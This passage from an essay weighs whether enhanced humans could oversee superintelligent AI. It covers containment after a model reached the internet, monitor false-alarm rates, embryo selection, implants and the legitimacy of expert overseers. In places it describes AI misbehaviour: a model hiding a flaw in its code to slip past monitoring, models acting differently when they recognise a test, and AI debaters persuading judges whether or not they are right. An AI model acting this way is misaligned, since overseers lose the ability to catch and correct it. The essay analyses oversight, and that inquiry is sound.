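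Scientific research has a similar problem. For *AI in Science: Early Insights*, Codreanu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who estimated that AI saves them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. They conclude that as AI speeds up some stages of research, the bottleneck moves to later ones such as testing and checking. A more intelligent scientist might choose better hypotheses to test, but would still have to wait for slow experimental steps such as growing cells.

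OpenAI now relies heavily on containing its models during training. It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, the company now trains its frontier models without a live internet connection and uses its strongest models to continually test the containment. A model has to pass one review before staff can use it and another before its release. A central system can also stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order.

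### A stop button and a reason to press it

Thirty-five seconds is fast, but somebody has to give the order. If an AI does harm at a steady rate, the total is:

harm = rate × (time to notice + time to stop)

Suppose the overseers take a day (86,400 seconds) to notice and the system takes another 35 seconds to stop. Halving the stopping time would reduce the harm by about 0.02%, while halving the time to notice would reduce it by almost half. If nobody notices at all, the stop button makes no difference, like the off switch in Wiener's example.

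A company can avoid some of the delay by deciding in advance what counts as a reason to stop. The Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026) says that OpenAI's training jobs stop automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, so no overseer has to work out what the model was trying to do. The rule doesn't cover a model that stays offline and hides a flaw in its code, and it is hard to think of an equally simple rule that would.

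Monitoring for vaguer signs of trouble produces false alarms. Suppose an AI takes a million actions a day, of which ten are dangerous, and a monitor flags nine of those ten along with one in every thousand harmless actions. Reviewers then have about 1,009 alarms a day. At five minutes each, this is 84 hours of work, enough for ten people. Because more than 99% of the alarms are false, the reviewers may well stop looking carefully. A monitor with a tenth as many false alarms would reduce the work to about nine hours a day, which one or two people could manage.

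OpenAI is also trying to move part of the oversight earlier. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes that developers have structured safety documents before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally these would be safety cases, the comprehensive, evidence-based arguments about risk that other safety-critical industries use. For now OpenAI calls them "an aspirational north star", and accepts that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity.

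A safety case gives reviewers weeks instead of seconds and, as Green recommends, puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead. But in Green's scheme, the public or an elected body approves the report. A company that writes and judges its own safety case has a strong commercial reason to approve it.

### Which failures more intelligence would repair

The failures in these three fields have five main causes. Most cases involve more than one, so the table gives the clearest example of each cause.

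| What was lacking | Example | Would a more intelligent overseer help? |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Engineers have more code to review than they can read | Somewhat, until the AI produces more |
| Attention | Radiologists accept a wrong rating that they could have corrected | Perhaps a little |
| Authority | Police officers can't decide whether their department uses facial recognition | No |
| Incentive | Judges risk more blame for releasing people than for detaining them | No |
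| Understanding | Physicians can't diagnose a very rare disease | Yes |

An overseer may have the authority to reject one result but no authority over anything else. In Detroit, police arrested a man based on a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", and the department disciplined the detective. But the chief had also said that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and Green holds him and the companies that made the system more responsible than the detective. A brilliant detective might have prevented that arrest, but the department would have kept using the system.

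More intelligence could even worsen the effects of bad incentives. A judge who wants to avoid blame would become better at justifying her decisions, and a company's safety reviewer would write a more convincing case for a model the company was determined to release.

Supporters of enhancement can reasonably answer most of this by pointing out that, until recently, organisations mainly used AI systems whose mistakes people could recognise if they looked properly. It isn't surprising, then, that lack of understanding caused only a minority of recorded failures, and its share should grow as the systems improve. Microsoft's results already point that way, since the physicians missed most of the hard cases even though nobody distracted them or gave them a reason to get the diagnosis wrong.

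In the same study, physicians without references were 61 percentage points behind the AI, and those with textbooks and the internet were 47 points behind. Access to these references closed about a quarter of the gap. Enhancement, specialist training or a good AI assistant might close some of the rest. The study tested none of these, though hospitals could already try the last two.

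## How much human enhancement could deliver, and how soon

No method has yet produced an enhanced human, so Premise 3, that enhancement can supply the missing understanding in time, is a forecast. Whether it comes true depends on how far each method could raise a person's ability and how long it would take before the people it produced could start work as overseers. Some methods could also change what those people care about.

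Most estimates of what enhancement could deliver are in IQ points. IQ tests have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so about two thirds of people score between 85 and 115. Nobody knows how many points an overseer of a superintelligence would need. Recchia and colleagues found a correlation of 0.25 between people's numeracy and their accuracy in judging AI answers. If IQ predicted accuracy as well as numeracy did, five extra points would raise accuracy by less than a tenth of a standard deviation, though the experiment probably understated the correlation.

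### Choosing among embryos

Embryo selection is the only genetic method that companies already sell. In in vitro fertilisation (IVF), a clinic fertilises several eggs outside the body. A laboratory can read each embryo's DNA from a few cells and work out a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of thousands of genetic variants on a trait. The parents then choose the embryo with the highest score. Compared with picking an embryo at random, the expected gain in IQ is roughly:

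gain ≈ 15 × √(R²/2) × E[max of n]

R² is the share of the variation in IQ across the population that the score explains. The formula halves it because children of the same parents have only half as much genetic variation as the population. E[max of n] is the expected distance, in standard deviations, between the best of n random draws from a normal distribution and the average. It is 1.16 for five embryos and 1.54 for ten. With ten embryos, the gain is 15 × 0.158 × 1.54, or about 4 IQ points, if R² is 0.05, and 15 × 0.224 × 1.54, or about 5, if R² is 0.10.

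| What the score captures | R² | Gain with five embryos | Gain with ten embryos |
|---|---|---|---|
| About as much as published scores did in 2019 | 0.05 | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| About as much as the best published scores of the early 2020s | 0.10 | 3.9 | 5.2 |
| As much as one company's score did by 2026 | 0.164 | 5.0 | 6.6 |
| The effects of all common variants, without error | 0.33 | 7.1 | 9.4 |
| Nearly all inherited differences between siblings | 0.50 | 8.7 | 11.5 |

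The last row matches an estimate that Shulman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom published in 2014. According to *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blog post about their paper, they simulated 10 million couples and assumed a standard deviation of 7.5 IQ points among siblings. Even with such a good score, they expected selection alone to have significant but probably not drastic effects over the next 50 years, according to their abstract in MIRI's *New Paper* (2013).

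Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019), in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, simulated embryos by randomly pairing the genomes of 919 young Greek men as if they were couples. They used an existing polygenic score that explained 4.3% of the variation in IQ. Choosing the highest-scoring of ten embryos gained about 3 IQ points. With five embryos, the typical yield of an IVF cycle, the gain was about 2.5 points.

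These are averages, and any one child could turn out very differently. Karavani and colleagues considered a case in which a better score adds 6 IQ points. The child's IQ would still have a 95% chance of falling between 88 and 125, and about a one in four chance of being below the population average. They also looked at 28 large families whose children had grown up. According to Carmi Lab's *Questions and answers on our paper*, the child with the best score for height was the tallest in only a quarter of them, although scores predict height much better than they predict IQ.

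Estimates have risen only slightly since then. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a blog post by a geneticist, estimates that a polygenic score could explain at most 14% of the variation in IQ, enough to gain 6 IQ points by selecting from ten embryos. Doubling that gain would take about a thousand embryos, according to the post. For comparison, a person's IQ results differ by an average of 8 points between two tests taken 30 days apart.

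By 2026 a company that sells embryo screening had a genetic score that explained 16.4% of the variation in results on a short reasoning test. The score predicted differences between siblings slightly less well than differences between strangers. But short tests measure ability imprecisely, which makes any score look weaker than it is. After correcting for both, the expected gain from choosing the highest-scoring of ten embryos is about 7 IQ points. The company keeps its method secret, so other researchers can't rebuild the score to check it.

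Some embryos don't survive freezing, and others fail to implant. Gwern Branwen's *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* models these losses with data from two groups of IVF patients. With the best score of 2016, the realistic gain fell to 0.39 points in one group and 0.68 in the other. Clinics don't offer such screening as standard care, and professional societies have warned that it isn't ready, according to *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care*, a 2026 review. Live Science (2026) reports no agreement on how accurate a score must be before clinics should use it.

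An institution that wants clever overseers would do much better to recruit them than to rely on selection. If IQ follows a normal curve, about one person in 740 scores 145 or more, which is roughly 11 million people worldwide. A selected child of average parents would score about 105. Selection could matter more if a whole population used it, since a 5-point rise in the average would nearly triple the share of people above 145. That would serve Benson-Tilsen's hope for a society with many more brilliant people, but it would hardly help anyone who needed a dozen overseers better than the best living candidates.

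### Repeated selection and editing

Iterated embryo selection would compress many generations into a few years. Shulman and Bostrom describe four steps:

1. Test a number of embryos and select the best.
2. Take stem cells from them and turn these into eggs and sperm, which might take six months or less.
3. Combine the new eggs and sperm to make more embryos.
4. Repeat until the genetic changes have added up.

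Shulman and Bostrom estimate that repeatedly selecting the best of ten embryos would raise IQ by less than 65 points after five rounds and less than 130 after ten. Even half that gain would be radical enhancement. In 2013, MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) thought repeated selection might be the only method besides brain emulation that could substantially change the odds of building safe AI, though it was unsure whether they would improve or worsen.

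Researchers have bred mice from eggs and sperm grown from stem cells, but nobody has made a human baby this way. *Iterated embryo selection*, an encyclopedia entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives 2033 as the median forecast for the first such birth. Branwen guessed in 2016–17 that the full procedure was more than ten years away and would cost between $1 million and $100 million. He compares it with human cloning, which was widely expected but, as far as anyone knows, has never happened.

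The predicted gains are also an extrapolation. Researchers build polygenic scores from data on people within the ordinary range, where the effects of different variants add up. Those effects may not keep adding up in someone with thousands more favourable variants than anyone has ever had. An IQ of 200 would also have no clear meaning, because there is no population on which to calibrate the test.

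Editing would change an embryo's DNA directly instead of choosing among existing combinations. A Chinese scientist announced the first births from edited embryos in 2018, but he had targeted resistance to HIV. Nobody has edited an embryo to raise intelligence. Each variant has a very small effect on intelligence, and researchers using a polygenic score often can't tell which variant affects the brain and which are just its neighbours on the same stretch of DNA. Suppose each correct edit adds 0.2 IQ points. A hundred edits would add 20 points if they all hit the right variant, but only about 7 if a third of them did. Every edit also risks damaging the embryo.

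*SRG 4*, a reading guide to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, mentions a related idea called "spell-checking", which would remove the rare harmful mutations that everyone carries. Building a whole genome from scratch could in principle combine all these changes, though Branwen expected that to cost about $1 billion and take more than 15 years to develop. Some advocates hope to edit the brain cells of adults, to avoid waiting for a child to grow up. They would have to deliver many edits safely to billions of cells, and some of the variants may have their effect before birth.

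### Drugs and stimulation

Drugs and electrical stimulation are the only methods that could enhance adults today, and their effects are small. In 2020, Carl Roberts and colleagues pooled trials in healthy adults and found that methylphenidate, which doctors prescribe for attention disorders, improved performance on cognitive tests by about a fifth of a standard deviation. Modafinil, a drug for sleep disorders, improved it by about an eighth.

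These drugs may increase effort more than ability. In 2023 Elizabeth Bowman and colleagues gave 40 healthy people a stimulant or a placebo and asked them to choose the most valuable set of items that would fit in a bag. With the drugs, people worked longer and tried more combinations, but they chose less well and were no more successful than with the placebo. Staying alert would still help an overseer reviewing hundreds of alarms late at night, and it might reduce the lapses of attention behind some oversight failures in hospitals.

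Results for brain stimulation are mixed. A 2015 review of a common technique, which passes a weak current through the scalp, found no reliable effect of a single session on healthy people's thinking. A later experiment with a different kind of current improved older people's memory for at least a month. By comparison, Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob estimated in 2018 that an extra year of school adds between 1 and 5 IQ points, about as much as embryo selection could add.

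### Brain implants

A brain-computer interface records the activity of neurons and turns it into commands for a machine. *Clinical Trials*, a page on the website of Musk's implant company, Neuralink, lists two active trials in 2026, one in which people with paralysis control a computer and a robotic arm, and one for people with severe speech impairments. A trial for people with severe vision loss is due to follow. Vance's *The Merge* profiles the company's first patient, Noland Arbaugh, who moves a cursor by thought. Myle's *Neuralink's Brain Implant Turned Imagined Speech Into Audible Words* reports that the speech implant has turned a patient's imagined words into speech, in the voice the patient had before falling ill. Moran's *Brain implants are beginning to move from science fiction into clinical trials* (2026) reports that some speech implants already work in people's homes at close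 to the speed of natural conversation.

All these devices restore an ability the patient has lost, and none has made a healthy person reason better. Merge Labs, co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, has broader ambitions. In January 2026 it announced about $250 million of funding from investors including OpenAI. It plans to connect with neurons through molecules and ultrasound instead of electrodes. It presented itself as a research laboratory and had no product to sell.

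Supporters often say that the link between people and computers is too slow. Pugnet (2026), in *Phase Lock*, calls this "the bandwidth problem" and argues that people are trying to steer AI through inadequate keyboards and screens. He thinks controlling AI from outside will work for only a few more years, after which people will need to couple their values and intentions to it directly, and that they have only a short time to set the terms.

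Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, give a reason to doubt that a faster link would help. They estimate that human behaviour carries only about 10 bits of information per second, although the senses take in about a billion. For example, an expert types about 120 words a minute, or 10 characters a second, and English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, which makes 10 bits per second. They get similar figures for tasks such as playing video games and solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded. For comparison, a high-quality YouTube video needs roughly 8 million bits per second, according to Caltech Magazine's *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought*.

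A better connection to the brain would change little if the brain is the bottleneck. Scientific American's *The Unbelievable Slowness of Thinking* reports that Musk wants an implant so that thoughts can bypass slow speech and writing. Zheng and Meister predict that such an implant would still carry about 10 bits per second, so a telephone would serve him as well. Neuralink's results so far fit that prediction. In 2024 the company reported that Arbaugh controlled a cursor through his implant at 8 bits per second, compared with about 10 for its engineers using a mouse.

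Other neuroscientists object that the estimate leaves out the unconscious processing behind every movement, such as keeping one's balance. The exact figure is also uncertain. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Angle, who runs the implant company Paradromics, puts the limit on perception and behaviour at under 50 bits per second. A page of text contains around 3,000 bits, so at 10 bits per second an overseer would need about 208 days without sleep to take in a 60,000-page proof. At 50 bits per second she would need about 42 days, and an AI could have written many more proofs by then.

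An implant could get around this limit by doing some of the thinking itself, so the overseer might reach conclusions that her own brain could not have produced. But the implant would have done the difficult part, and she would have to trust it as she would trust an AI assistant. Unlike an assistant's conclusions, the implant's might feel like her own, and the experiments on over-reliance suggest that this could make its mistakes harder to notice.

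### Brain emulation

To make a brain emulation, researchers would scan a brain in enough detail to record its cells and connections, then simulate it on a computer. In 2024 an international team published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 600,000 times as many. A wiring diagram also leaves out much that affects how a brain works, such as how its connections change as it learns.

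If emulation worked, it could increase human ability more than any other method here, and it would deal with Wiener's gap in speed between people and machines. An emulation that ran a thousand times as fast as a person could do a year's work in under nine hours. Its owners could also copy it, turning one trusted reviewer into ten thousand. But nobody can say when the first emulation will run, and a society with the computers and neuroscience to build one might find it easier to build a superintelligence.

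### How the delays compare with forecasts for AI

A child whose parents choose an embryo in December 2026 will turn 18 in 2045 and could finish a doctorate in the early 2050s. Branwen dates the first baby from polygenic screening to mid-2020, so the oldest such child is now about six. Nobody has tested whether selecting for intelligence works as predicted.

| Method | Gain shown in healthy people | Possible ceiling | Earliest adult overseers | Risk of value drift |
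|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embryo selection | None yet | About 10 IQ points | 2045 | Low |
| Repeated selection | None | Perhaps 100 points | Mid-2050s | Unknown |
| Embryo editing | None | Unknown, possibly large | After 2045 | Unknown |
| Drugs and stimulation | Small, on some tasks | A few points | Now | Some, usually temporary |
| Brain implants | None | Unknown | Unknown | High if they alter thinking |
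| Brain emulation | None | Very high | Unknown | High |

The date for repeated selection assumes that the 2033 forecast is right and that doctors start immediately. Five six-month rounds would take until mid-2035, and the first children would turn 18 in 2054.

Forecasts for AI vary widely. The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) says that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development. Embryos that parents choose today would then be newborns. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) covers a broader milestone, AI that beats 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert expected this in 2050, assuming it comes this century. But the institute polled its panel in April and May, before AI proved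 the Unique Games Conjecture and the Riemann hypothesis.

If the later date is right, a child selected now would be about 23 when the milestone arrived, and might have an IQ 5 points higher than a sibling's. Methods with larger effects would still come too late or have no expected date. So the slower forecast would allow modest enhancement in time, but not the radical enhancement that premise 3 seems to need.

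The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* suggests that narrow AI for biotechnology might speed up research on human enhancement. This would help most with implants and edits to adult brains, because any method that starts with children would have to wait for them to grow up. Doctors would still need years of trials to find out whether a change to the brain was safe.

These timelines are why many advocates want governments to halt AI development first. If the children of repeated selection began research at 25, in 2061, and needed 20 years to solve alignment, a halt would have to last until 2081. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has been in force since 1970, about as long as that halt would need to last, but several countries have built nuclear weapons in that time. Enhancing adults could shorten the halt, if it worked. People who want enhanced overseers without a halt have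 to hope that AI progress stalls by itself.

A halt would also ease a worry that MIRI raised in 2013. Cleverer people might be wiser about AI, but they might also build it sooner, because work on making AI powerful can be split among more people than work on making it safe. Benson-Tilsen answers with a "reversal test". Hardly anyone thinks that making people less intelligent would reduce the danger, and it would be a surprising coincidence if the present level were the safest. This is a reasonable argument about the long run, but without a halt, AI companies could be the first to benefit, by hiring the first enhanced adults.

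Public opinion could cause further delay. In the surveys that *Iterated embryo selection* cites, between 13% and 28% of people approved of testing embryos for intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom note that attitudes to IVF were similar before the first IVF baby in 1978 and became much more favourable afterwards.

### Whether enhanced people come "pre-aligned"

The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* claims that humans come "pre-aligned" in a way that AIs don't, because the smartest people have the same basic prosocial motivations as everyone else. If so, scientists could make people more intelligent without first working out how to give them good values. Yudkowsky and Soares make this claim only for modest enhancement, where the enhanced researchers would not have to keep their minds intact while growing into something millions of times larger.

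Embryo selection fits the claim best. The parents could have had the same child by chance, and selection doesn't alter an existing adult, whose values could then drift. The child would normally learn what to care about from family, friends and school, but a programme that raised children to oversee a superintelligence would not give them an ordinary childhood.

Selection can bring unwanted traits along with intelligence. Carmi Lab warns that a genetic tendency towards higher IQ is associated with higher risks of anorexia and autism. The company with the 16.4% score found no increase in autistic traits among American children with higher scores, and fewer symptoms of several other conditions. Neither finding covers honesty or concern for others, which matter more in an overseer. One round of selection would probably change these very little, but after ten rounds, any trait that happened to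 go with a high score could be far stronger, much as training an AI on human approval strengthens whatever wins approval.

The claim is weaker for methods that act directly on an adult brain, because doctors have already seen such treatments change what people want. Some patients with Parkinson's disease take drugs that imitate dopamine, a chemical involved in motivation. In a study of about 3,000 patients published in 2010, 17% of those taking such drugs had a problem such as compulsive gambling, shopping or eating, compared with 7% of the others. *Aligning Superintelligent Humans* describes a patient who could press a button to stimulate an electrode in her brain, and who neglected her obligations to keep pressing it. These patients were ill, however, and a device for improving thought might avoid the circuits involved in motivation. The implants now in trials for movement and speech mostly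 read signals from the brain, so they give little evidence about devices that would alter it.

The same post argues that enhanced people could guard against value drift by introspection, because they can observe their own minds much better than a company can observe its AI. The author would design an implant that keeps converting its results back into ordinary brain activity, so that the person could still notice changes. The author also expects most harmful changes to be disabling, like an addiction, and therefore not very dangerous to others. But a change such as reduced empathy for outsiders would leave a person just as capable, and the author admits having no tools for changes that are hard to predict.

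Experiments suggest that introspection is a weak safeguard. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces, then secretly handed them the photograph they had rejected. People noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps, and many gave reasons for the choice they hadn't made. Higher intelligence may not fix this. Richard West and colleagues found in 2012 that people who did better on cognitive tests were no better at recognising their own biases. This counts against Yudkowsky and Soares's hope that enhanced researchers would catch their own rationalisations, although nobody has tested people beyond the present human range.

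A commenter on *Aligning Superintelligent Humans* proposes a different safeguard for brain emulations. The person would change one small part at a time and leave an earlier version running that could undo the change. This might catch obvious damage. But the earlier version would be less capable than the one it was judging, so it would face a comprehension gap too. After many changes, the original person would be in the same position as an ordinary human overseeing a superintelligence.

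### The comparison with letting AI solve alignment

Yudkowsky and Soares reject the plan of having AI solve the alignment problem, and critics say that relying on enhanced humans repeats that plan with a different kind of mind. An enhanced brain, like an AI, is a complicated system that nobody can take apart and verify. They argue that anyone who fears a machine much smarter than people should also fear people with an IQ of 300 who still crave status. And if a human mind could become far more intelligent without losing its good values, perhaps an AI that behaves well today could too.

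Supporters of enhancement reply that people already value one another's welfare at least partly for its own sake, while an AI may not. Training rewards an AI for its outputs, so it may give kind answers for reasons unrelated to kindness, and those reasons could lead it to behave differently once it became more powerful. Enhancing someone who already has roughly the right aims is a biological problem, while giving an AI those aims is an unsolved problem in computer science.

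The reply is convincing for someone slightly above the present range of human ability, because billions of human lives show how people of different abilities behave. It becomes less convincing as the enhancement grows, because no one like the enhanced person has ever lived, and it barely applies to an implant that does much of the thinking itself. AI is also easier to study, because researchers can copy a model, test it and record everything that happens inside it, although it may behave differently when it recognises a test.

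Yudkowsky and Soares want a slow pace, which would let people see how each group turned out before going further. If a programme added 15 IQ points per generation and waited until each group was 25 before starting the next, it would take 75 years to add 45 points. The third group would not be ready until about 2101.

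## Whether ordinary people could trust enhanced overseers and hold them to account

Suppose enhancement works and a small group of people can follow a superintelligence's reasoning, but the medicines regulator isn't one of them. When the AI designs its next drug, an enhanced overseer examines the reasons for it and tells her that it is safe. She couldn't follow the AI, and she can't fully follow the overseer either, so there is still a comprehension gap, but now it is between people.

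Premise 4 is that enhanced people would use their understanding on behalf of everyone else. Ordinary people would be unwise to take that on faith. To hold the overseers to account, they would need to be able to judge the overseers' explanations and replace anyone who was incompetent or dishonest. They might also ask why understanding a machine better should give anyone the power to decide what it does.

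### Danaher's argument about rule by algorithm

Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy*, an article from 2016, looks at these problems in a less extreme setting, the data-mining software that governments use to pick out likely tax evaders or criminals. By "algocracy", or rule by algorithm, he means a system in which software structures and limits the ways people can take part in decisions. No machine has to seize power. His argument has two premises:

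1. A legitimate way of making public decisions must let people take part in it and comprehend it.
2. Increasing reliance on algorithms leaves less scope for either.

He concludes that this reliance threatens legitimacy, which gives a government the right to enforce its decisions. Good results count in an algorithm's favour, but he thinks legitimacy also depends on the procedure. For example, a court that reached accurate verdicts by mistreating witnesses would not be legitimate.

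Danaher illustrates the problem with Amazon's warehouses, where software assigns each item to whatever shelf has room. The staff know that this saves space and time, but they can't find anything without the software's directions. That may not matter much in a warehouse, but it matters more when a government uses similar software to decide whom to investigate, because a government can force people to comply. Danaher thinks it is then not enough for citizens to know that the software finds likely tax evaders, and that they should be able to scrutinise the factors behind its decisions, although they don't need every detail.

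Danaher defends premise 2 on different grounds from Wiener and Christiano. They were concerned with what an overseer has to know to prevent harm, whereas he is concerned with what citizens have to be able to know before anyone may exercise power over them. On his view, a perfectly safe system could still lack legitimacy. An enhanced overseer's private understanding of the system would not make it legitimate.

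Giving up the algorithms would have costs too, since they catch tax evaders whom officials miss and might be less biased. Danaher therefore considers four ways to keep both the algorithms and human participation:

- People could review what the algorithms do and overrule them.
- Biomedical enhancement could improve everyone's ability to acquire knowledge, as Danaher himself had proposed in 2013.
- Citizens could use cameras and other devices to watch the authorities, a practice called "sousveillance", or watching from below.
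- Each person could form a partnership with an AI, either as a separate assistant or as part of the body.

Danaher doubts that any of these would be enough alone. Sousveillance gives citizens more data but no better grasp of what an algorithm does with it. An AI assistant could help them understand, but most people would depend on whoever built it, and they might end up deferring to it, since chess teams that deferred to their computers did well. Some philosophers would reply that a person's tools can be part of their mind. Danaher answers that someone who uses a calculator doesn't consciously understand the steps of the calculation, and he thinks legitimate participation requires conscious understanding.

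Merging with the machine might give people that understanding, but the technology is speculative and everyone would have to do it. Danaher also wonders whether people would remain separate individuals after merging. If they didn't, merging would eliminate the individuals whose participation he wants to protect.

### From algocracy to epistocracy

Human review of algorithms fails because too few people can do it, and the same problem applies directly to enhanced overseers. Some algorithms are too complex for anyone to review. Hardly any citizens have the knowledge to review the rest, so citizens and courts would have to rely on experts to tell them what the algorithm was doing. Danaher doubts that they would have the confidence to challenge those experts. Rule by algorithm would then become epistocracy, rule by those who know more.

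People already defer to experts on most public questions, as Danaher admits. He regards this as a compromise that society should escape if it can, and he warns that data-mining could widen the gap between experts and everyone else. Enhancing the experts would widen it further. A citizen who doubts an ordinary expert can study the subject at university, but most people could not close the gap by studying if understanding the AI required a brain implant or genetic advantages from birth.

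Danaher's objection to enhancement relies on the philosopher Nicholas Agar's distinction between modest and radical enhancement, and he first assumes that enhancement would be modest. Suppose that, on an invented scale of comprehension, most people score 100, experts 140 and the most gifted people 160, but following a certain algorithm takes 1,000. Raising everyone to 160 would remove the experts' advantage over the public but leave everyone 840 points short of following the algorithm. Modest enhancement might therefore prevent epistocracy, but it would not prevent algocracy.

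Review and enhancement might work better together. The law could forbid public bodies to use any algorithm that the most able humans, at 160 on the invented scale, can't understand. Enhancement could then raise everyone else to 160, so that they no longer depended on experts. Danaher tentatively considers some such combination the most viable solution but is pessimistic about it. Companies and governments would resist the legal limit, and the enhancements might come too late or reach only the rich. Enhanced citizens would also still need to be taught how, for example, a tax algorithm works.

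Danaher's proposal is almost the reverse of the case for enhanced overseers. He would enhance the public instead of a small group, and his legal limit would exclude a superintelligence whose reasons no modestly enhanced person could follow.

Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, objects that Danaher's argument is too simple. Volkov argues that opacity can undermine legitimacy, but only by causing violations of people's rights and of obligations to them. For example, a benefits office that can't tell a claimant why it refused him may deny him a fair chance to appeal. The wrong would be the loss of that chance, so the office might be able to use an opaque system if it protected his chance to appeal in another way. Volkov adds that algorithms don't seem to have such obligations in the relevant sense, so standards developed for human government apply to them with less force.

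That gives some support to the case for algorithms but not to the case for enhanced overseers, because an enhanced human is still a human official, with a duty to give reasons and answer for mistakes. If Volkov is right, an overseer whom nobody can understand may be harder to justify than an equally opaque machine.

### Being right and being in charge

Danaher modelled his argument on the work of the philosopher David Estlund. In *Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2007) accepts that some political decisions are better than others and that some people are better at recognising them, but he denies that this gives those people a right to rule. He calls this inference the "expert/boss fallacy" and would ask the expert, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?"

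A doctor may know exactly which operation a patient needs, but her right to perform it comes mainly from the patient's consent. Most people have never consented to their government, so expertise can seem an appealing alternative basis for political authority. In a debate on the website Cato Unbound (2006), Estlund considered what would follow if whoever knew best were entitled to make and enforce the laws. If Catholics were right about what the laws should be, they could impose them on everyone else, even if other people had sensible grounds for doubt.

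Estlund proposes that expertise can justify power only if the claim to expertise is acceptable to all reasonable points of view. A view can be mistaken and still count as reasonable, but he excludes crazy or vicious views, such as the belief that one's own race should rule the others. Enhanced overseers would probably fail this test. Estlund points out that any highly educated group might share some trait that distorts its moral judgement. Researchers know to check for race, class, gender and religion, but there may be other traits that nobody has thought of. Enhanced people might all have had rich parents or an odd childhood, or the enhancement might have changed their values. A citizen who suspected this could be wrong, but the suspicion would be reasonable, which on Estlund's account is enough to defeat the overseers' claim to power.

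The economist Bryan Caplan replied in *The Bossy Majority* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that majorities boss people around too, and without knowing better. If a panel of economists stops voters from imposing a tariff, it prevents the majority from bossing consumers around. Mulligan objects more generally that Estlund's standard would also rule out democracy and every other plausible form of government. If so, the standard can't be a reason to prefer ordinary overseers to enhanced ones.

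Jason Brennan, another defender of epistocracy, agrees with Estlund that expertise doesn't confer authority. In Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *Return of the Philosopher King?*, he argues that the case for epistocracy needs only the claim that incompetent people should not have power over others. One system he describes is an "epistocratic veto", in which an elected body passes the laws and a more knowledgeable body can block them but can't make its own.

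A similar arrangement would suit the oversight of AI better than handing control to enhanced people. If voters approved a dangerous plan, they would impose the risk on people who had voted against it, and an enhanced panel could veto it on their behalf. A panel that could only veto plans would have much less power than one that could give the AI orders, though overseers who could block a cure for cancer might still demand something in return for letting it through.

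Estlund doesn't rule out legitimate bosses, as he made clear in *On Bosses* (Cato Unbound, 2006). His own model is a jury trial. A verdict binds people even when it is wrong, partly because trials are better than chance at finding the truth. He thinks democratic laws bind people for a similar reason, and that democracy is the most accurate procedure that all reasonable people could accept. Experts take part in trials as witnesses. Enhanced people could likewise give evidence about the AI to an ordinary jury or parliament, which would have to judge whether to believe them and then make the decision.

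### Goldman's five ways to judge an expert

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree, without becoming an expert herself. He lists five things she can look at:

1. the arguments each expert gives;
2. whether other experts agree;
3. what qualified people think of each expert, including formal credentials;
4. each expert's interests and biases;
5. each expert's track record.

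Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, replies that these are the right things to look at, but that judging them properly takes expertise. He compares a novice who tries to judge them with an expert who makes confident pronouncements on somebody else's field. Suppose a second enhanced overseer tells the regulator that the new drug will damage the liver after twenty years. The regulator would have to choose between the two overseers.

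**Arguments.** Goldman distinguishes two ways of learning from an argument. The regulator might check whether its premises are true and support the conclusion, but she would understand too few of them. Or she might judge the overseers by how they argue. If one answers every objection and the other has no reply, the first probably knows more. But Goldman warns that polish can mislead, and Levy thinks a well-prepared debater will outshine a genuine expert who lacks debating skill. In experiments with AI debaters, a debater's presentation swayed human judges whether or not the debater was right. An enhanced person could probably sway people this way better than any ordinary lawyer, so an overseer's fluency would be very weak evidence. It would be more useful to have the rival overseers narrow their dispute to one fact that the regulator could look up.

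**Agreement.** Goldman shows with probability theory that numbers count only if the experts are at least partly independent. Let H be the claim that the drug is safe, and X and Y two overseers who both believe it. The strength of their joint evidence is:

[P(X believes H | H) / P(X believes H | not H)] × [P(Y believes H | X does, and H) / P(Y believes H | X does, and not H)]

The second bracket equals 1 if Y is as likely to follow X when X is wrong as when X is right. Y then adds no evidence, even if Y follows X only 80% of the time. Suppose each overseer calls 90% of safe drugs and 30% of unsafe drugs safe, and the regulator initially considers a drug equally likely to be safe or unsafe.

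| Who tells the regulator that the drug is safe | Odds that it is safe | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| One overseer | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| Ten overseers, nine of whom copy the first | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| Two independent overseers | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| Ten independent overseers | 59,049 to 1 | 99.998% |

The regulator would struggle to tell which row she was in. Enhanced overseers might have the same implant or have gone to the same special school. They might also have learned about the drug from the AI, and so be like people repeating a rumour. Levy adds that good scientists depend on one another all the time, and that outsiders can't easily tell healthy dependence from unhealthy dependence.

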